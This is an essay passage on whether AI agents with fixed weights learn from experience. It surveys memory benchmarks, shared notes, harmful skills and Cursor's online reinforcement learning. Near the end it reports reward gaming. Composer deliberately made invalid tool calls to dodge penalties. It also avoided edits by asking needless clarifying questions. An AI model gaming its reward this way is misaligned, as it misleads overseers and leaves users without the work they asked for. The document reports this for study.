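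Success can also change the problems a laboratory chooses. The International HapMap Project, which began studying human genetic variation in the early 2000s, sampled more than 250 genomes. Felsenfeld and Wetterstrand estimate that sequencing them all might have cost more than $2.5 billion then, so the project sequenced selected regions instead. Cheaper sequencing later made much larger studies possible, which led to new questions and required more analysis. NHGRI leaves that analysis out of its cost curve. A centre could therefore read each base far more cheaply while its scientists spent as long as before reaching a discovery.

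Good evidence that laboratories grow steadily more productive exists only for procedures they repeat, and even there much of the gain came in jumps when new equipment arrived. The evidence does not establish that laboratories generally become more productive at discovery over time. Testing this would require following the same laboratories for many years, recording who joined and left, and having independent experts rate the difficulty of each project before the work began.

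## AI agents tested with and without earlier experience

Researchers can give an AI agent with fixed weights the same series of tasks twice, once with its memory of the earlier tasks and once without. This is impossible with a human laboratory, but deleting an agent's context and external memory returns it to its starting point. The tasks are equally hard in both runs, so the difference in scores measures the effect of the earlier experience, apart from random variation.

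### Forty questions about an unfamiliar database

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) compares agents with and without earlier experience on six sequences of related tasks. The sequences are 40 questions about a database, 19 bugs to fix in two software projects, 90 scans for mapping the radio channels in use, 20 sets of patient data for estimating survival with a fictional disease, 12 forecasts of a furniture retailer's sales, and 120 hands of poker against opponents with fixed habits. Each sequence has a hidden structure that an agent can discover by doing the tasks but cannot know from its training. Two or three experts reviewed each task to check that it was realistic and that earlier work would help with later work.

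The database holds Amazon product listings and reviews for office products, electronics and musical instruments. Asawa and colleagues gave its tables and columns obscure names. Electronics reviews are in a table called g2_reviews, for example, and a column called vrf records whether the reviewer bought the product. Electronics prices are in whole cents, while the other two groups use dollars. The agent can run up to 15 exploratory queries before it answers each question. A wrong answer earns nothing, and a correct one earns:

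score = 1 − (queries used ÷ 15)

When asked for the number of verified purchases in electronics, an agent that already knows the names needs one query and scores 0.93, while an agent without earlier experience needs two or three more queries to find the names.

After the twentieth question the database changes, as a company's might when it moves to a new system. A new column holds the current electronics prices, but the old column is still there, so an agent that relies on what it learned earlier will get a plausible but wrong answer and no error message. A new table also replaces one of the tables for musical instruments, which loses some of its rows and is renamed with the suffix "_legacy". To do well on the last 20 questions, an agent must stop using some of the knowledge that helped it with the first 20.

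### Gain as a share of the room for improvement

The gain is the score of a stateful run, in which the agent keeps its experience, minus the score of the same system run stateless on the same tasks. Scores on different tasks have different scales, and an agent that starts near the maximum has little left to gain. Asawa and colleagues therefore divide the gain by the room for improvement:

normalized gain = (stateful − stateless) ÷ (maximum − stateless)

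Suppose agent A averages 0.40 on the database questions when it starts fresh each time and 0.55 when it keeps its experience. It gains 0.15 out of a possible 0.60, or 25%. Agent B averages 0.70 without experience and 0.76 with it, so it gains 0.06 out of a possible 0.30, or 20%. A therefore benefits more from its experience, although B scores higher in both conditions.

A low score without experience can make the gain from experience look better than it is. In the sales task, Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.6 ended with almost the same total whether it kept its whole history (10.02 out of 12) or wrote notes on a notepad (10.07). The notepad version gained more (5.79 compared with 4.84) because it had scored lower without experience. The scores without experience are also less reliable, because Asawa and colleagues ran most systems five times with experience but only once without it. The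 margins of error on each task's gain do not include the noise in that single run.

### A quarter of the possible gain

The tests covered twelve combinations of a model and a way of keeping experience. The simplest way is to leave the whole history of the sequence in the model's context. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding harness, also keeps one conversation but compresses the older parts when it grows long. Mem0 extracts short memories from the work and retrieves the ten that seem most relevant at each step, and ACE updates a playbook of lessons after each task. The table gives the normalized gain for four of the combinations. The averages are as published, and the figures for each task are calculated from the published totals.

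| Task | Whole history, Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | Mem0, GPT-5.4 | ACE, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales forecasts | 71% | 65% | 42% | 13% |
| Database questions | 25% | 44% | 36% | 7% |
| Radio channels | 24% | 35% | 20% | 0% |
| Software bugs | 23% | 6% | 27% | 18% |
| Patient survival | 7% | −13% | −3% | 13% |
| Poker | 3% | 7% | −2% | 0% |
| Average | 25.4% | 23.9% | 20.2% | 8.6% |
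| Cost of a full run | $30.4 | $38.6 | $18.3 | $62.8 |

Sonnet 4.6 with its whole history had the highest average of the twelve. The margins of error for the first three columns are between 3.6 and 5.9 percentage points, so their order is uncertain. ACE is clearly behind all three, although it cost the most.

The sales task accounts for almost half of the best system's average, which would be 16% without it. In that task, the agent receives one store's sales for the previous year and has to forecast demand at all three stores. An agent that has kept its files has several years of data from different stores, while an agent starting afresh has only the latest year from one. Similarly, in the radio task, an agent without earlier scans cannot detect a transmitter that is silent during the current scan. Much of the gain in both tasks therefore comes from the extra data in earlier records, which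 would also help a human team, rather than from getting better at forecasting or analysis.

The database task is more like getting to know a workplace. Sonnet's average score rose from 0.16 without its history to 0.38 with it. Part of the rise came from avoiding failure, since runs without the history often scored zero.

Experience helped most systems little in poker and the survival task, and sometimes made them worse. Sonnet with a notepad won almost two-thirds less at poker than when it treated every hand as its first. In the survival task, the agent never learns its score, so it can improve only by noticing how the studies relate to each other, and misleading correlations within each study make that hard.

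Asawa and colleagues conclude that leaving the history in the context works better than dedicated memory systems, but the evidence for this varies by system. With OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the notepad (7.8%) and ACE (8.6%) did much worse than the full history (20.1%), but Mem0 matched it at about the same cost.

The full history also has two drawbacks that these scores do not reflect. It is lost when the session ends, and it keeps growing. If each database question added 5,000 tokens, the agent would carry 195,000 tokens of old work into the fortieth question, and a million-token context would be full after 200 questions. Caching reduces the cost of reprocessing the same text, but the cost per question would still tend to rise with experience, whereas the cost per unit on a factory's learning curve falls. External memory can stay small, and other models can use it too, as *Learning on the Job* (2026)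 tested.

The online leaderboard, Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench*, gives slightly different figures. Sonnet with its full history and Claude Code tie at 24.1%, and ACE falls to 7.7%. Mem0 rises to 22.4%, ahead of the 18.9% that the same model scores with its full history. In November 2026 the leaderboard still listed only the original twelve systems, whose models date from April 2026 or earlier, so the figures may understate what newer models can do.

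### Outdated beliefs and neglected notes

An agent can fail to learn by ignoring new information or by losing what it knew before. Researchers call the ability to take in new information plasticity and the ability to keep using old information stability. To separate the two, Asawa and colleagues divided each sequence at the points where conditions change, such as the arrival of a new poker opponent. The gain on the first task after a change measures stability, because the agent has only its earlier experience to rely on. The gain on the remaining tasks measures plasticity, because by then it has seen the new conditions. Each part counts in proportion to the number of tasks it covers, and together they make up the whole:

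normalized gain = stability part + plasticity part

Sonnet with a notepad had the largest stability part but adapted less well to new conditions. Agents with the full history and Claude Code adapted fastest. GPT-5.4 with its full history and ACE showed almost no stability, so they gained mainly from meeting the same conditions repeatedly and did worse after each change. The stability figures are based on few observations, because only three of the 90 radio scans begin a new stage, and the agent has no experience to keep before the first of those.

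A common failure was to form a wrong belief early and keep it even after feedback showed that the answers were wrong. The migration in the database task makes such beliefs harmful because an agent that queries the old price column sees a normal result. When the German weather code book changed, by contrast, Hut 8 knew that its copy no longer worked.

Agents also made the opposite mistake of giving up sound knowledge too quickly. In the sales task, one agent let two rounds of feedback override what it knew about long-term demand. After scoring 0.945, it decided it had overestimated demand for a king-size bed frame in New York and forecast flat sales of about 230 a year for the next five years. When its score slipped to 0.936, it forecast growth of about 16% a year, reaching 580.

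In the survival task, an agent had the right information in its notes but did not use it. It had to estimate survival for 36 groups of patients, and the fifteenth dataset lacked the variables that defined 28 of them. The agent had seen these variables in earlier studies, but decided that they belonged to "a different study schema" and gave all 28 groups the same estimates. It scored 0.005, about what it would have scored by submitting the study's overall average for everyone. Better storage would not have prevented this error, because the agent did not recognize that its notes were relevant.

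### Sequential work in other tests

Agents also gained from earlier experience in *ContinualSkillBench* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which tested three models on 100 tasks in each of five fields: law, finance, healthcare, office work and mathematics. In the sequential runs, the agent received feedback after each task and could write or revise "skills", reusable instructions for later tasks. In the independent runs, it lost its history and skills before every task. The sequential runs scored higher in 14 of the 15 combinations of model and field, and the average score rose by 16.9%, from 0.46 to 0.54.

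That comparison includes only tasks on which both runs produced a valid answer. With failed runs included, sequential work did better in 13 of the 15 combinations and raised the average by 16.2%. The percentages are relative to the starting score, while the normalized gains above are relative to the room for improvement. On the normalized scale, a rise from 0.46 to 0.54 is a gain of about 14%.

Guan and colleagues also tested whether the written skills caused the improvement. With two of the models in three of the fields, the average score was 0.469 for independent work, 0.585 when the agent kept its history and feedback but could not write skills, and 0.582 when it could. The skills added nothing on average. They tended to help when a task required one exact answer and to hurt when it was open-ended, perhaps because they made the agent stick too closely to earlier solutions. The weakest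 model, GPT-4o, wrote more skills than GPT-5.3-Codex but used them less often.

Healthcare had the largest gains. GPT-5.3-Codex raised its score on healthcare questions with one exact answer from 0.32 to 0.86. An agent could improve that much by learning from the feedback what form the answer should take, so some of the gains may have little to do with medicine. Such conventions are a small part of professional expertise, though new employees have to learn them too.

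How much experience helps also depends on how closely the tasks are related. *AgentCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) compared task sequences built so that an agent could reuse solutions, evidence or procedures from earlier tasks with sequences that did not guarantee this. Differences between memory designs in how well they took in new information were clearer in the built sequences. In the ordinary sequences, and on tasks held back from the sequence, memory often helped little and sometimes made performance worse. Asawa and colleagues also designed their tasks to reward experience, so a company whose jobs have less in common can probably expect less than their best system's 25%.

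Lessons from one kind of work can interfere with another. In *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026), an agent repaired code over 12 rounds in which the same families of problems recurred. When it stored its lessons separately for each family, its average score was 0.063 higher than with one common memory, and 0.055 higher than that of an agent that never updated its memory. The common memory was therefore slightly worse than no updates. At Lockheed, by contrast, experience with one version of an airliner still helped with the next.

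Some newer models have done better in similar tests. *SCLATE* (2026) tested ten models on 346 rounds of work spread over 30 simulated workdays. Every model scored higher in each setup with memory than in the same harness without it. But adding a separate memory system to the harness's own lowered the score in 11 of 50 comparisons.

An agent may also do better in a long run because it has more time, which can look like learning. *EdgeBench* (2026) controlled for this by giving Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 the same 12 hours on each of 17 tasks, either as one continuous run or as six separate two-hour attempts of which only the best counted. The continuous runs did better, so the improvement did not come only from more tries. But in each continuous run the agent stayed on one task and kept its unfinished work, so some of its advantage came from not having to start again. The result also does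 not show that the agent would do better on a new task.

### Completion scores without a control

The *Continual Learning Exam* uses more realistic work than most of these tests, but it lacks the comparison needed to measure learning. Its 120 tasks each have five levels, which are successive assignments in the same job. In one task, the agent does the job of an engineer who maintains an old processor design. It works out which later bug fixes affect the company's chips, then diagnoses a faulty counter, adapts the fixes to the old design, tests its security, and writes a notice for customers. To pass a level, the agent must satisfy every item on a checklist, with 27 items on average. It must pass each level to reach the next, and levels it does not reach count as failures. The weights stay fixed, but the harness can keep memories and skills from one task to the next.

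The best system, Claude Code with Claude Opus 5, completed 47.7% of the 600 levels when agents received feedback and a second attempt after a failure. It finished all five levels in 28 of the 120 tasks. With one attempt and no feedback, it completed 42.2% of the levels. The increase reflects both the feedback and the extra attempt, and an agent that learned nothing might still pass more levels with a second try.

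The 47.7% does not show whether the agent learned either. An agent that never improved, with a constant 76% chance of passing each level it reached, would complete about 47% of the levels and finish all five in about 25% of the tasks. Opus 5 finished all five in 23%. The pass rates on later levels are also inconclusive, because the agent reaches those levels only in tasks where it has already done well, and their checklists are longer.

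The choice of harness made a large difference. With the same six models, the Hermes-Agent harness completed an average of 28.2% of the levels and OpenClaw completed 16.8%. Better memory may explain some of this gap, but so may better tools or instructions. The CLE Team describes the control that would isolate the effect of experience, which is to run the same model on the same tasks but return the harness to its initial state before each one. Its published results do not include that comparison.

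### How far the gains extend

Agents with fixed weights benefit from earlier work when they can keep a record of it. On tasks designed to reward experience, the best of Asawa and colleagues' systems captured about a quarter of the possible improvement. The average across Guan and colleagues' tests was closer to a seventh. Results on individual tasks ranged from large gains to losses, so neither figure is a general rate of learning for AI agents.

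The task sequences are too short to show how long improvement continues. The six in *Continual Learning Bench* have between 12 and 120 tasks, and an agent can learn most of what there is to know about the database's names and units within a few dozen questions, after which its score should level off. These tests cover something like a new employee's first weeks, while people at Boeing's plant were still finding ways to build the B-17 faster after thousands of airplanes.

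*From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) reports a small test in which GPT-5.4 built a weather-forecasting model after completing two, four or six earlier tasks. Its first attempt was better than a fresh agent's by 3.6, 5.5 and 5.3 points respectively, but its final result was no better in any of the three cases. Each case was run only once, so the pattern could be due to chance.

Nobody yet knows whether a quarter of the possible gain is good or bad by human standards. On the database task, Sonnet captured 25% of the improvement open to it. The demanding maximum scores do not explain this result. A perfect score on that task requires 40 correct answers without a single query, but an agent that learned the database well enough to need one query per question would still capture about 92% of the same improvement.

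Snorkel AI is working on human baselines for some of the tasks. Measuring human gain will be harder than measuring human scores, because people cannot forget earlier questions on request. A stateless human run of the database task would need different people for each of the 40 questions, with enough people per question to average out individual differences.

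## A shared written memory for agents with fixed weights

Many agents can read the same written memory, so a thousand instances could avoid a mistake that only one of them has made, just as a corrected part helped every worker at the car plant.

*Learning on the Job*, by Valentin Tablan, Scott Taylor and Kristoffer Bernhem, tested such a memory on customer service at a simulated bank. All three work for The Memory Company, which makes Spark, the memory system they used.

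### From a failed conversation to a rule

The 97 tasks come from τ-bench, a collection of simulated customer-service jobs. Another model plays the customer and has a goal that the agent cannot see. The agent uses tools to read and change a bank's database, and it solves a task only if the database ends up exactly as it should. It can search about 700 policy documents, but nobody tells it the rules in advance. The best published systems solve about 25% of the tasks in a single attempt, and only about 40% when their instructions contain the relevant documents.

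Suppose a customer who travels a lot asks for the highest cash-back card without an annual fee. The agent searches the memory for similar requests, finds nothing and applies for the wrong card. After the conversation, the harness reports the failure and shows the agent the correct actions. The agent then writes one main rule of the form "when a customer wants this, then do that", with the exact product and tool names. Spark stores the rule with a question a later agent might ask in the same situation. A search can then find the rule even if the customer words the request differently at the next attempt.

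Tablan and colleagues compared two kinds of feedback. With verdicts, the agent learns only whether it succeeded. After a failure it doesn't know the right action, so it may only write a warning against what it did. With corrections, it also receives the verified sequence of actions after each failure, as in the example. The harness then rejects any rule that leaves out a decisive detail, such as an amount.

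The agent attempted every task once in each of four rounds. The memory was empty at the start, and the agent could add to it only after a conversation ended. In the control runs, the same model could search the policy documents but had no memory. The difference therefore excludes anything the agent could have learned from the documents alone.

### Gains over four attempts

| Model | Memory | Success rate per attempt | Tasks solved at least once |
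|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | None | 6.4% | 13 |
| | Own, from verdicts | 10.3% | 16 |
| | Own, from corrections | 17.0% | 32 |
| | Sonnet's, from corrections | 28.9% | 51 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | None | 24.8% | 40 |
| | Own, from corrections | 39.7% | 62 |
| | Mistral's, from corrections | 31.4% | 46 |

Verdicts raised the success rate of Mistral Large, a model that companies can run on their own computers, by 3.9 percentage points, to 1.6 times the control rate. That gain could be as small as 0.8 points. Corrections raised the rate by 10.6 points, to 2.6 times the control rate, with an uncertainty range of 5.7 to 15.7 points. Sonnet, which started from a much higher success rate, gained 14.9 points from corrections.

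The improvement appeared after the first round, as expected if the memory caused it. In the first round, Mistral solved 9 tasks with corrections and 6 in the control runs, and Sonnet solved 26 with corrections and 22 in the control runs. By the fourth round, Mistral had reached 23 with corrections and Sonnet 48, while the control results had stayed about the same.

Mistral's gain looks larger than Sonnet's when expressed as a multiple because Mistral started so low. Corrections produced 11% of the possible improvement for Mistral and 20% for Sonnet. These averages include the first round, when the agent had no lessons about its current task. In the fourth round alone, the shares were about 18% and 33%.

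Without memory, Mistral never solved 84 of the tasks. It solved 5 of these at least once with verdicts and 22 with corrections. The individual results suggest that some of the 22 successes were due to luck. Mistral failed four of the tasks in the first round and then solved them three times in a row, as it should if it had learned from the first failure. But it solved three others in the first round, before it had any lesson about them, and it solved 13 of the 22 only once.

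### One model reading another's notes

Tablan and colleagues tested whether a company that changes its AI supplier could keep what its agents had learned. They froze the memory that each of the two models had built from corrections and let the other model read it but not add to it.

Sonnet scored 6.6 points higher with the notes of a much weaker model than it had without memory. Mistral scored 28.9% with Sonnet's notes, which was 22.4 points higher than without memory and above the 23.7% it reached in its best round with its own notes. Both models had received verified solutions to the tasks they failed, so Sonnet may have written better rules. Sonnet had also solved more tasks, which gave it more successful conversations to learn from.

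The two gains differ mainly in how many tasks one model had solved that the other had not. Sonnet had solved 49 tasks that Mistral never solved alone, and with Sonnet's notes Mistral succeeded in about 31% of its attempts at them. Mistral had solved only seven tasks that Sonnet never solved alone. Sonnet's success rate on those with Mistral's notes was 32%, but with so few tasks the true figure could be anywhere from 5% to 63%.

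Transfer may not always work this well. Tablan and colleagues cite an earlier study in which a model performed worse with another model's memory than with none, because the notes included habits that suited only the model that wrote them.

### Recurring work and new problems

The main objection to these results is that the agent attempted the same 97 tasks four times, and corrections gave it the answers. Tablan and colleagues reply that the memory does more than store answers, because the agent has to recognize the situation from what the customer says, the conversation differs each time, and the rules also help a different model. The first two points are fair, but the third is weak, because a correct answer would also help any model that can read it.

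The first round provides some evidence about new tasks. By the end of that round, the memory held lessons from nearly all the other tasks, yet the agents did about as well as the controls. The lessons therefore helped little or not at all with tasks the agent had not met before. Tablan and colleagues suggest this is because each task depends on its own rule. A bank whose cases had more in common might get a different result.

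The feedback was also unusually good, because the evaluator always knew whether the agent had succeeded and what it should have done. Real customers may complain late, wrongly or not at all. A wrong correction could do lasting damage, because the harness instructs the agent never to contradict or weaken a rule marked as verified. Each condition ran only once. The company has an interest in a good result, but it has released the harness and data so that others can repeat the test.

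The study therefore shows that an agent can get better at recurring work if someone reliably tells it the right answer. Plenty of office work is like this, and so was some of the work at Bletchley Park, where codebreakers could reuse an index or a crib as long as the Germans kept their habits.

*Holding a Steady Course* (Fan, Steenhoek and colleagues, 2026) offers better evidence about new problems. It uses 166 tasks in 20 series. The tasks in a series follow a similar workflow and get progressively harder, and each comes up only once. After each task, a program checks the result against a list of requirements. The memory system, KEEL, then turns what worked into reusable skills and what failed into lessons, and it withdraws a claim if later evidence contradicts it.

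Claude Opus 4.6 completed 44.0% of the tasks without memory and 65.7% with KEEL, a gain equal to 39% of the possible improvement. On the first task of each series, when neither method had anything to draw on, KEEL did no better than a simpler way of keeping skills, but it did better at every later position. Experience with one task can therefore help with the next if the two are closely related.

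The gain depended heavily on the model. GPT-5.6 Sol improved by 6.0 points and GPT-5.4 by 4.2, while the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 37.3% to 28.9%. Memory also raised the cost per task with Opus from $0.19 to $0.80, and the cost per completed task from $0.43 to about $1.22. Some of the gain may have come from the extra computation.

### Notes that get worse with rewriting

Haiku's decline is one of many cases in which memory made an agent worse. An agent that adds a note after every job eventually has too many, so most memory systems have a model condense its experience into general lessons and revise those lessons as it gains more experience. Zhang, Lin and colleagues found that these revisions can destroy the value of the experience (*Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, 2026).

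Researchers gave GPT-5.4 a set of 19 puzzles from ARC-AGI, in which the solver works out the rule that turns one coloured grid into another. The model could solve all 19 without memory. It then went through them repeatedly, seeing the correct solution to each and updating its written lessons every time. After ten rounds, it solved only 10. When it instead wrote its lessons from all the solutions at once, it still solved all 19, so the solutions did not cause the decline.

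Testing a model on puzzles it has just solved can exaggerate a later drop in its success rate, because some of the successes may have been lucky. Zhang and colleagues therefore repeated the test ten times with 33 puzzles. The average success rate was 58.5% without memory and 38.5% after ten rounds of updates, a smaller but still serious loss.

To find the cause, they restricted what GPT-5.4 could do when it updated its memory:

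| How the model kept its experience | Accuracy after 400 steps |
|---|---|
| Rewrote earlier lessons | 43.2% |
| Only added lessons, with earlier ones in view | 50.0% |
| Added and deleted lessons without editing them | 64.0% |
| Only added lessons, without seeing earlier ones | 70.0% |
| Kept the full records and wrote no lessons | 76.6% |

The first summary of an experience loses information, and an early mistake influences later lessons. Rewriting makes this worse because it tends to remove the conditions under which a lesson applies. For example, "Clean the cup before putting it away, if the task asks for a clean cup" might become "clean objects before putting them away". In a simulated web shop, one bad entry made the agent more likely to keep clicking to the next page instead of buying the product. The agent's success rate rose when Zhang and colleagues deleted that entry.

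Newer models had the same problem when given free control of their memory. On the puzzles, Claude Sonnet 5 scored 40% without memory, rose to a peak of 58%, then fell to 48% after 400 steps. DeepSeek V4 Pro rose from 28% to 40%, then fell to 18%. Some decline from the peak is expected because the peak is the best of several measurements, but DeepSeek finished well below its score without memory. Seven published memory systems, including Mem0 and ACE, each declined from their peak in at least one setting.

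### Old lessons on a new task

Keeping full records can backfire when the work changes. *When Continual Learning Moves to Memory* (Hu, Long and Wang, 2026) tested this in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores. The agent first practised putting objects in places, such as a bowl on a fridge. It then practised a very similar job in which it had to clean the object first. After 200 practice tasks of each kind, it took a test of 100 new ones.

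| What the agent stored | Success with cleaning practice only | Success with the simpler job first |
|---|---|---|
| Full records | 80.5% | 71.0% |
| Short written insights | 65.5% | 72.0% |

Records of the simpler job lowered the agent's score by 9.5 points because they showed a complete procedure without the cleaning step. Written insights, such as checking countertops and tables first, applied to both jobs and raised the score by 6.5 points. In BabyAI, a simulation in which the agent moves around rooms and finds objects, earlier records lowered the score by 7.5 points and earlier insights raised it by 9.0. These results come from two runs of one model, Qwen-Plus, so the exact figures are uncertain.

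Hu and colleagues also found that an agent could get worse at an old job even when nothing had been deleted from its memory. When they stored each BabyAI insight separately, earlier experience raised success on the second job by 15 points. But after the agent practised the second job, its success on the first fell by 10 points, because searches returned the many new, nearly identical insights instead of the older ones. Saved files may therefore become harder to find, although they do not decay like the experience of Lockheed's workers.

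The results on full records and written lessons can be reconciled, because full records worked best when the next task closely resembled the last, and general lessons were safer when it differed. Also, the model in Hu and colleagues' tests wrote its insights from each task only once, whereas the worst results in the puzzle tests came from rewriting lessons. An agent could keep both the full records and the lessons, and go back to the record when a lesson seems doubtful.

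### Relevant instructions that do harm

Skills written by human experts can also make an agent fail. Dong, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Skills Can Be Harmful*, ran Claude Opus 4.6 on the same task with and without a skill, or with two different skills for the same kind of work. When one run failed and the other succeeded, they examined both to see whether a skill had caused the failure.

They confirmed 125 failures, and the agent had used a skill outside its proper scope in only two of them. Usually the skill was relevant but wrong in some detail, and the agent trusted it over the task's instructions. In one case, the task asked for net exports as a percentage of GDP, but the agent didn't multiply by 100, so every value was a hundred times too small. The values were correct in a comparison run. In 24 other cases, the agent did plausible work but saved it in the wrong place.

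Dong and colleagues found another 182 cases in which the agent succeeded but the skill at least doubled either the time or the number of tokens it used. The most common cause was excessive checking, as agents treated optional checklists as compulsory. These numbers do not measure how often skills do harm, because the researchers went looking for harmful cases. In a benchmark they cite, which gives a better idea of the frequency, expert-written skills helped on average but lowered the success rate on 16 of 84 tasks.

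A skill can interfere even if the agent never uses it. *The Regression Tax* (2026) compared agents with and without skills in nearly 6,000 runs of office work and found that just having a skill's description in the context could change what an agent did. The best skills stood out mainly because they caused fewer failures on tasks the agent could already do. In an example from *Not All Skills Help* (2026), a rule about checking music playback distracted an agent from the size of a product it was supposed to buy. The agent succeeded once the researchers hid the irrelevant rules.

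Helpful instructions can also make an agent better at things it should refuse to do. In *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026), skills that experts wrote for legitimate work raised accuracy on harmless requests by 8.7 points, but also raised the rate of unsafe actions on harmful requests by 12.7 points. A company that shares a memory among all its agents would spread both effects.

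### Could notes be enough?

Some people expect that, for most practical purposes, written memory will remove the need to change a model's weights, an idea known as prosaic continual learning. On this view, a long context, good summaries and detailed documentation are enough. After each job, the model writes a few short notes that every later session will load, and a full account that later sessions can look up if needed.

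Part of the argument is that a model can hold many days of notes. Suppose it can read a million tokens at once and reserves half of them for the current job. If it does ten jobs a day and writes 1,000 tokens of notes about each, the other half fills up in 50 days. If it writes only 1,000 tokens a day in total, the space lasts 500 days. By then the developer will probably have released a better model, which can take over the notes and condense them. Each new model improves general ability, while the notes supply details specific to one company, such as its preferred language or the location of its files.

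Supporters of this idea accept that today's models write poor notes, but they expect training to fix this. A developer could let one instance do a job and write notes, give the notes to a new instance, and reward the model according to how well the new instance does. Some of the new instance's jobs would be similar to the first and others quite different, so that the model also learned when to ignore its notes. A penalty for length would keep the notes short. The plan is reasonable and addresses several of the failures described above, but its supporters have not tested it. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026), a review of the field, describes a trade-off in which knowledge outside the weights is easier to add and inspect, but recall is less stable and there is less room for it. Better training might not remove this trade-off.

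The best objection to a shared written memory is that some skills are hard to write down. A fitter may be able to tell that a panel is about to jam without being able to explain how. In the puzzle tests, GPT-5.4 did much better with full records than with its own lessons from them, so the records contained something useful that it had failed to put into words. But the model could use that knowledge without stating it, which suggests that keeping full records partly answers the objection. A new worker who watches an experienced one for a week learns in a similar way.

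But full records take up a lot of space. If one job fills half a million tokens, a million-token context has room for the current job and the record of only one other. Reducing each job to 1,000 tokens of notes would condense it 500-fold, and Zhang and colleagues found that the most useful details disappear during condensing. The agent can keep the full account on disk, but then it has to realize that it needs to look something up.

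The bank tasks also show that knowing the right actions may not be enough. By the fourth round, each model had already solved every task or seen its verified solution, yet Mistral solved only 23 of the 97 and Sonnet 48. Poor notes explain part of Mistral's low score. With Sonnet's notes, it solved an average of 28 tasks per round, which closed only about a fifth of the gap between the two models. Most of the remaining gap probably reflects abilities in Sonnet's weights that Mistral could not acquire by reading, such as following a long procedure while dealing with a customer.

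## Putting experience into the weights by retraining and continual updates

When written notes cannot give a model an ability it lacks, its developer can change the weights. The developer can retrain the model at intervals, using experience collected over weeks or months, and release the result as a new version. It can also update the weights continually, every few hours or even after every job. The two methods differ mainly in how soon the model can use a new lesson. With either method, one update can benefit every copy of the model, including copies that work for people who never encountered the original problem.

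### What waiting costs

Suppose a model does 64 similar jobs one after another, and the first costs 1 unit. If it learned after every job along an 80% learning curve, the 64 jobs would cost about 23.9 units in total. If it never learned, they would cost 64. Now suppose the developer updates the model after jobs 16, 32 and 48, and each update lowers the cost to the level the curve has reached by then:

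16 × 1 + 16 × 0.410 + 16 × 0.328 + 16 × 0.288 ≈ 32.4

Other schedules give different totals:

| Updates | Total cost | Share of the possible saving |
|---|---|---|
| After every job | 23.9 | 100% |
| After every 8 jobs | 27.8 | 90% |
| After jobs 4, 16 and 32 | 28.7 | 88% |
| After jobs 16, 32 and 48 | 32.4 | 79% |
| After job 32 only | 42.5 | 54% |
| Never | 64 | 0% |

Three updates therefore achieve most of the saving. With even spacing, the total is 8.5 units higher than with learning after every job. About 7 of those units come from the first 16 jobs, where the curve is steepest, so the same number of updates saves more when the first comes early.

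These totals leave out the cost of training. If each update cost as much as the first job, updating after every job would add 63 units and bring the total to 86.9, which is higher than the total with no learning. Three early updates would bring it to 31.7. A developer with many customers can spread the training cost over more jobs, so frequent updates make more sense for a popular model.

If 64 copies of the model do all the jobs at once, the total is 64 no matter how fast the developer can retrain, because no copy finishes in time to help another. If 16 copies work in four rounds, with an update between rounds, the total is 32.4 again. The number of jobs done between updates matters more than the number of hours between them, and a model with millions of users can do many jobs in an afternoon.

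The example is also optimistic about retraining, because it assumes that a model retrained on 16 jobs would learn as much from them as a human team would. Current training methods generally need many more examples than that.

### Cursor's updates from user feedback

Cursor makes a code editor with built-in AI models and has published accounts of how it trains two of them on users' reactions. Its Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit and suggests it, and the programmer can press the Tab key to accept. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explains how Cursor turns accepted and rejected suggestions into training data. The method is reinforcement learning (RL), which makes high-reward actions more likely and low-reward actions less likely.

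In a simplified version, the model earns 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If p is the chance that the user accepts, then:

expected reward of a suggestion = 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

Showing a suggestion raises the expected reward only if the chance of acceptance is above 25%, so the model learns when to show nothing as well as what to suggest. Cursor's actual reward also depended on the size of the suggestion and the chance to make further ones elsewhere in the code.

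This kind of training needs fresh data after every update, because users' reactions to the old version's suggestions do not show how they would respond to the new version's. Cursor took 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and collect the data for the next step. Tab handled over 400 million requests a day, or 25–33 million per cycle. Even with updates this frequent, the model learned from large batches rather than from one job at a time.

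The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted a 28% higher share of them. If both figures are relative changes, the number of accepted suggestions stayed almost the same, since 0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01. Most of the benefit was that programmers saw fewer unwanted suggestions, which is useful but is weaker evidence that the model became better at predicting code.

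*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes a similar process for Composer, Cursor's agent that edits code and runs commands. Cursor collects billions of tokens from interactions with the current version, converts users' responses into rewards and adjusts all of the model's weights. It then tests the new version for significant regressions and releases it if the results are good. The cycle takes about five hours.

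Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 in a live test. Compared with the baseline, the agent's edits stayed in the user's code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and the delay before responses fell by 10.3%. This comparison is better evidence than a before-and-after figure, but Jackson and colleagues do not give margins of error or the number of updates behind these gains, so readers cannot calculate a progress ratio to compare with a factory's. The figures also come from Cursor, which sells the product.

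The reward also caused problems. Cursor originally discarded any example in which Composer made an invalid tool call, so Composer learned to make invalid calls deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail, avoiding a penalty. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as bad outcomes. Composer also avoided risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions, since it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. The share of responses with edits fell sharply until Cursor noticed and changed the reward.

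Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are harder to get away with in live use than in simulated training, because real users complain when the work does not get done. This is partly true, but a user may answer several unnecessary clarifying questions without complaining, and someone at Cursor still had to notice the falling edit rate.

Users usually respond within an hour of an edit, which makes a five-hour cycle possible. Cursor expects agents to take on longer tasks, with users checking in only every few hours or less often. Feedback would then be rarer, but it would be about a finished result. If a job's outcome takes six months to appear, faster training would barely shorten the wait.

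### Months between releases

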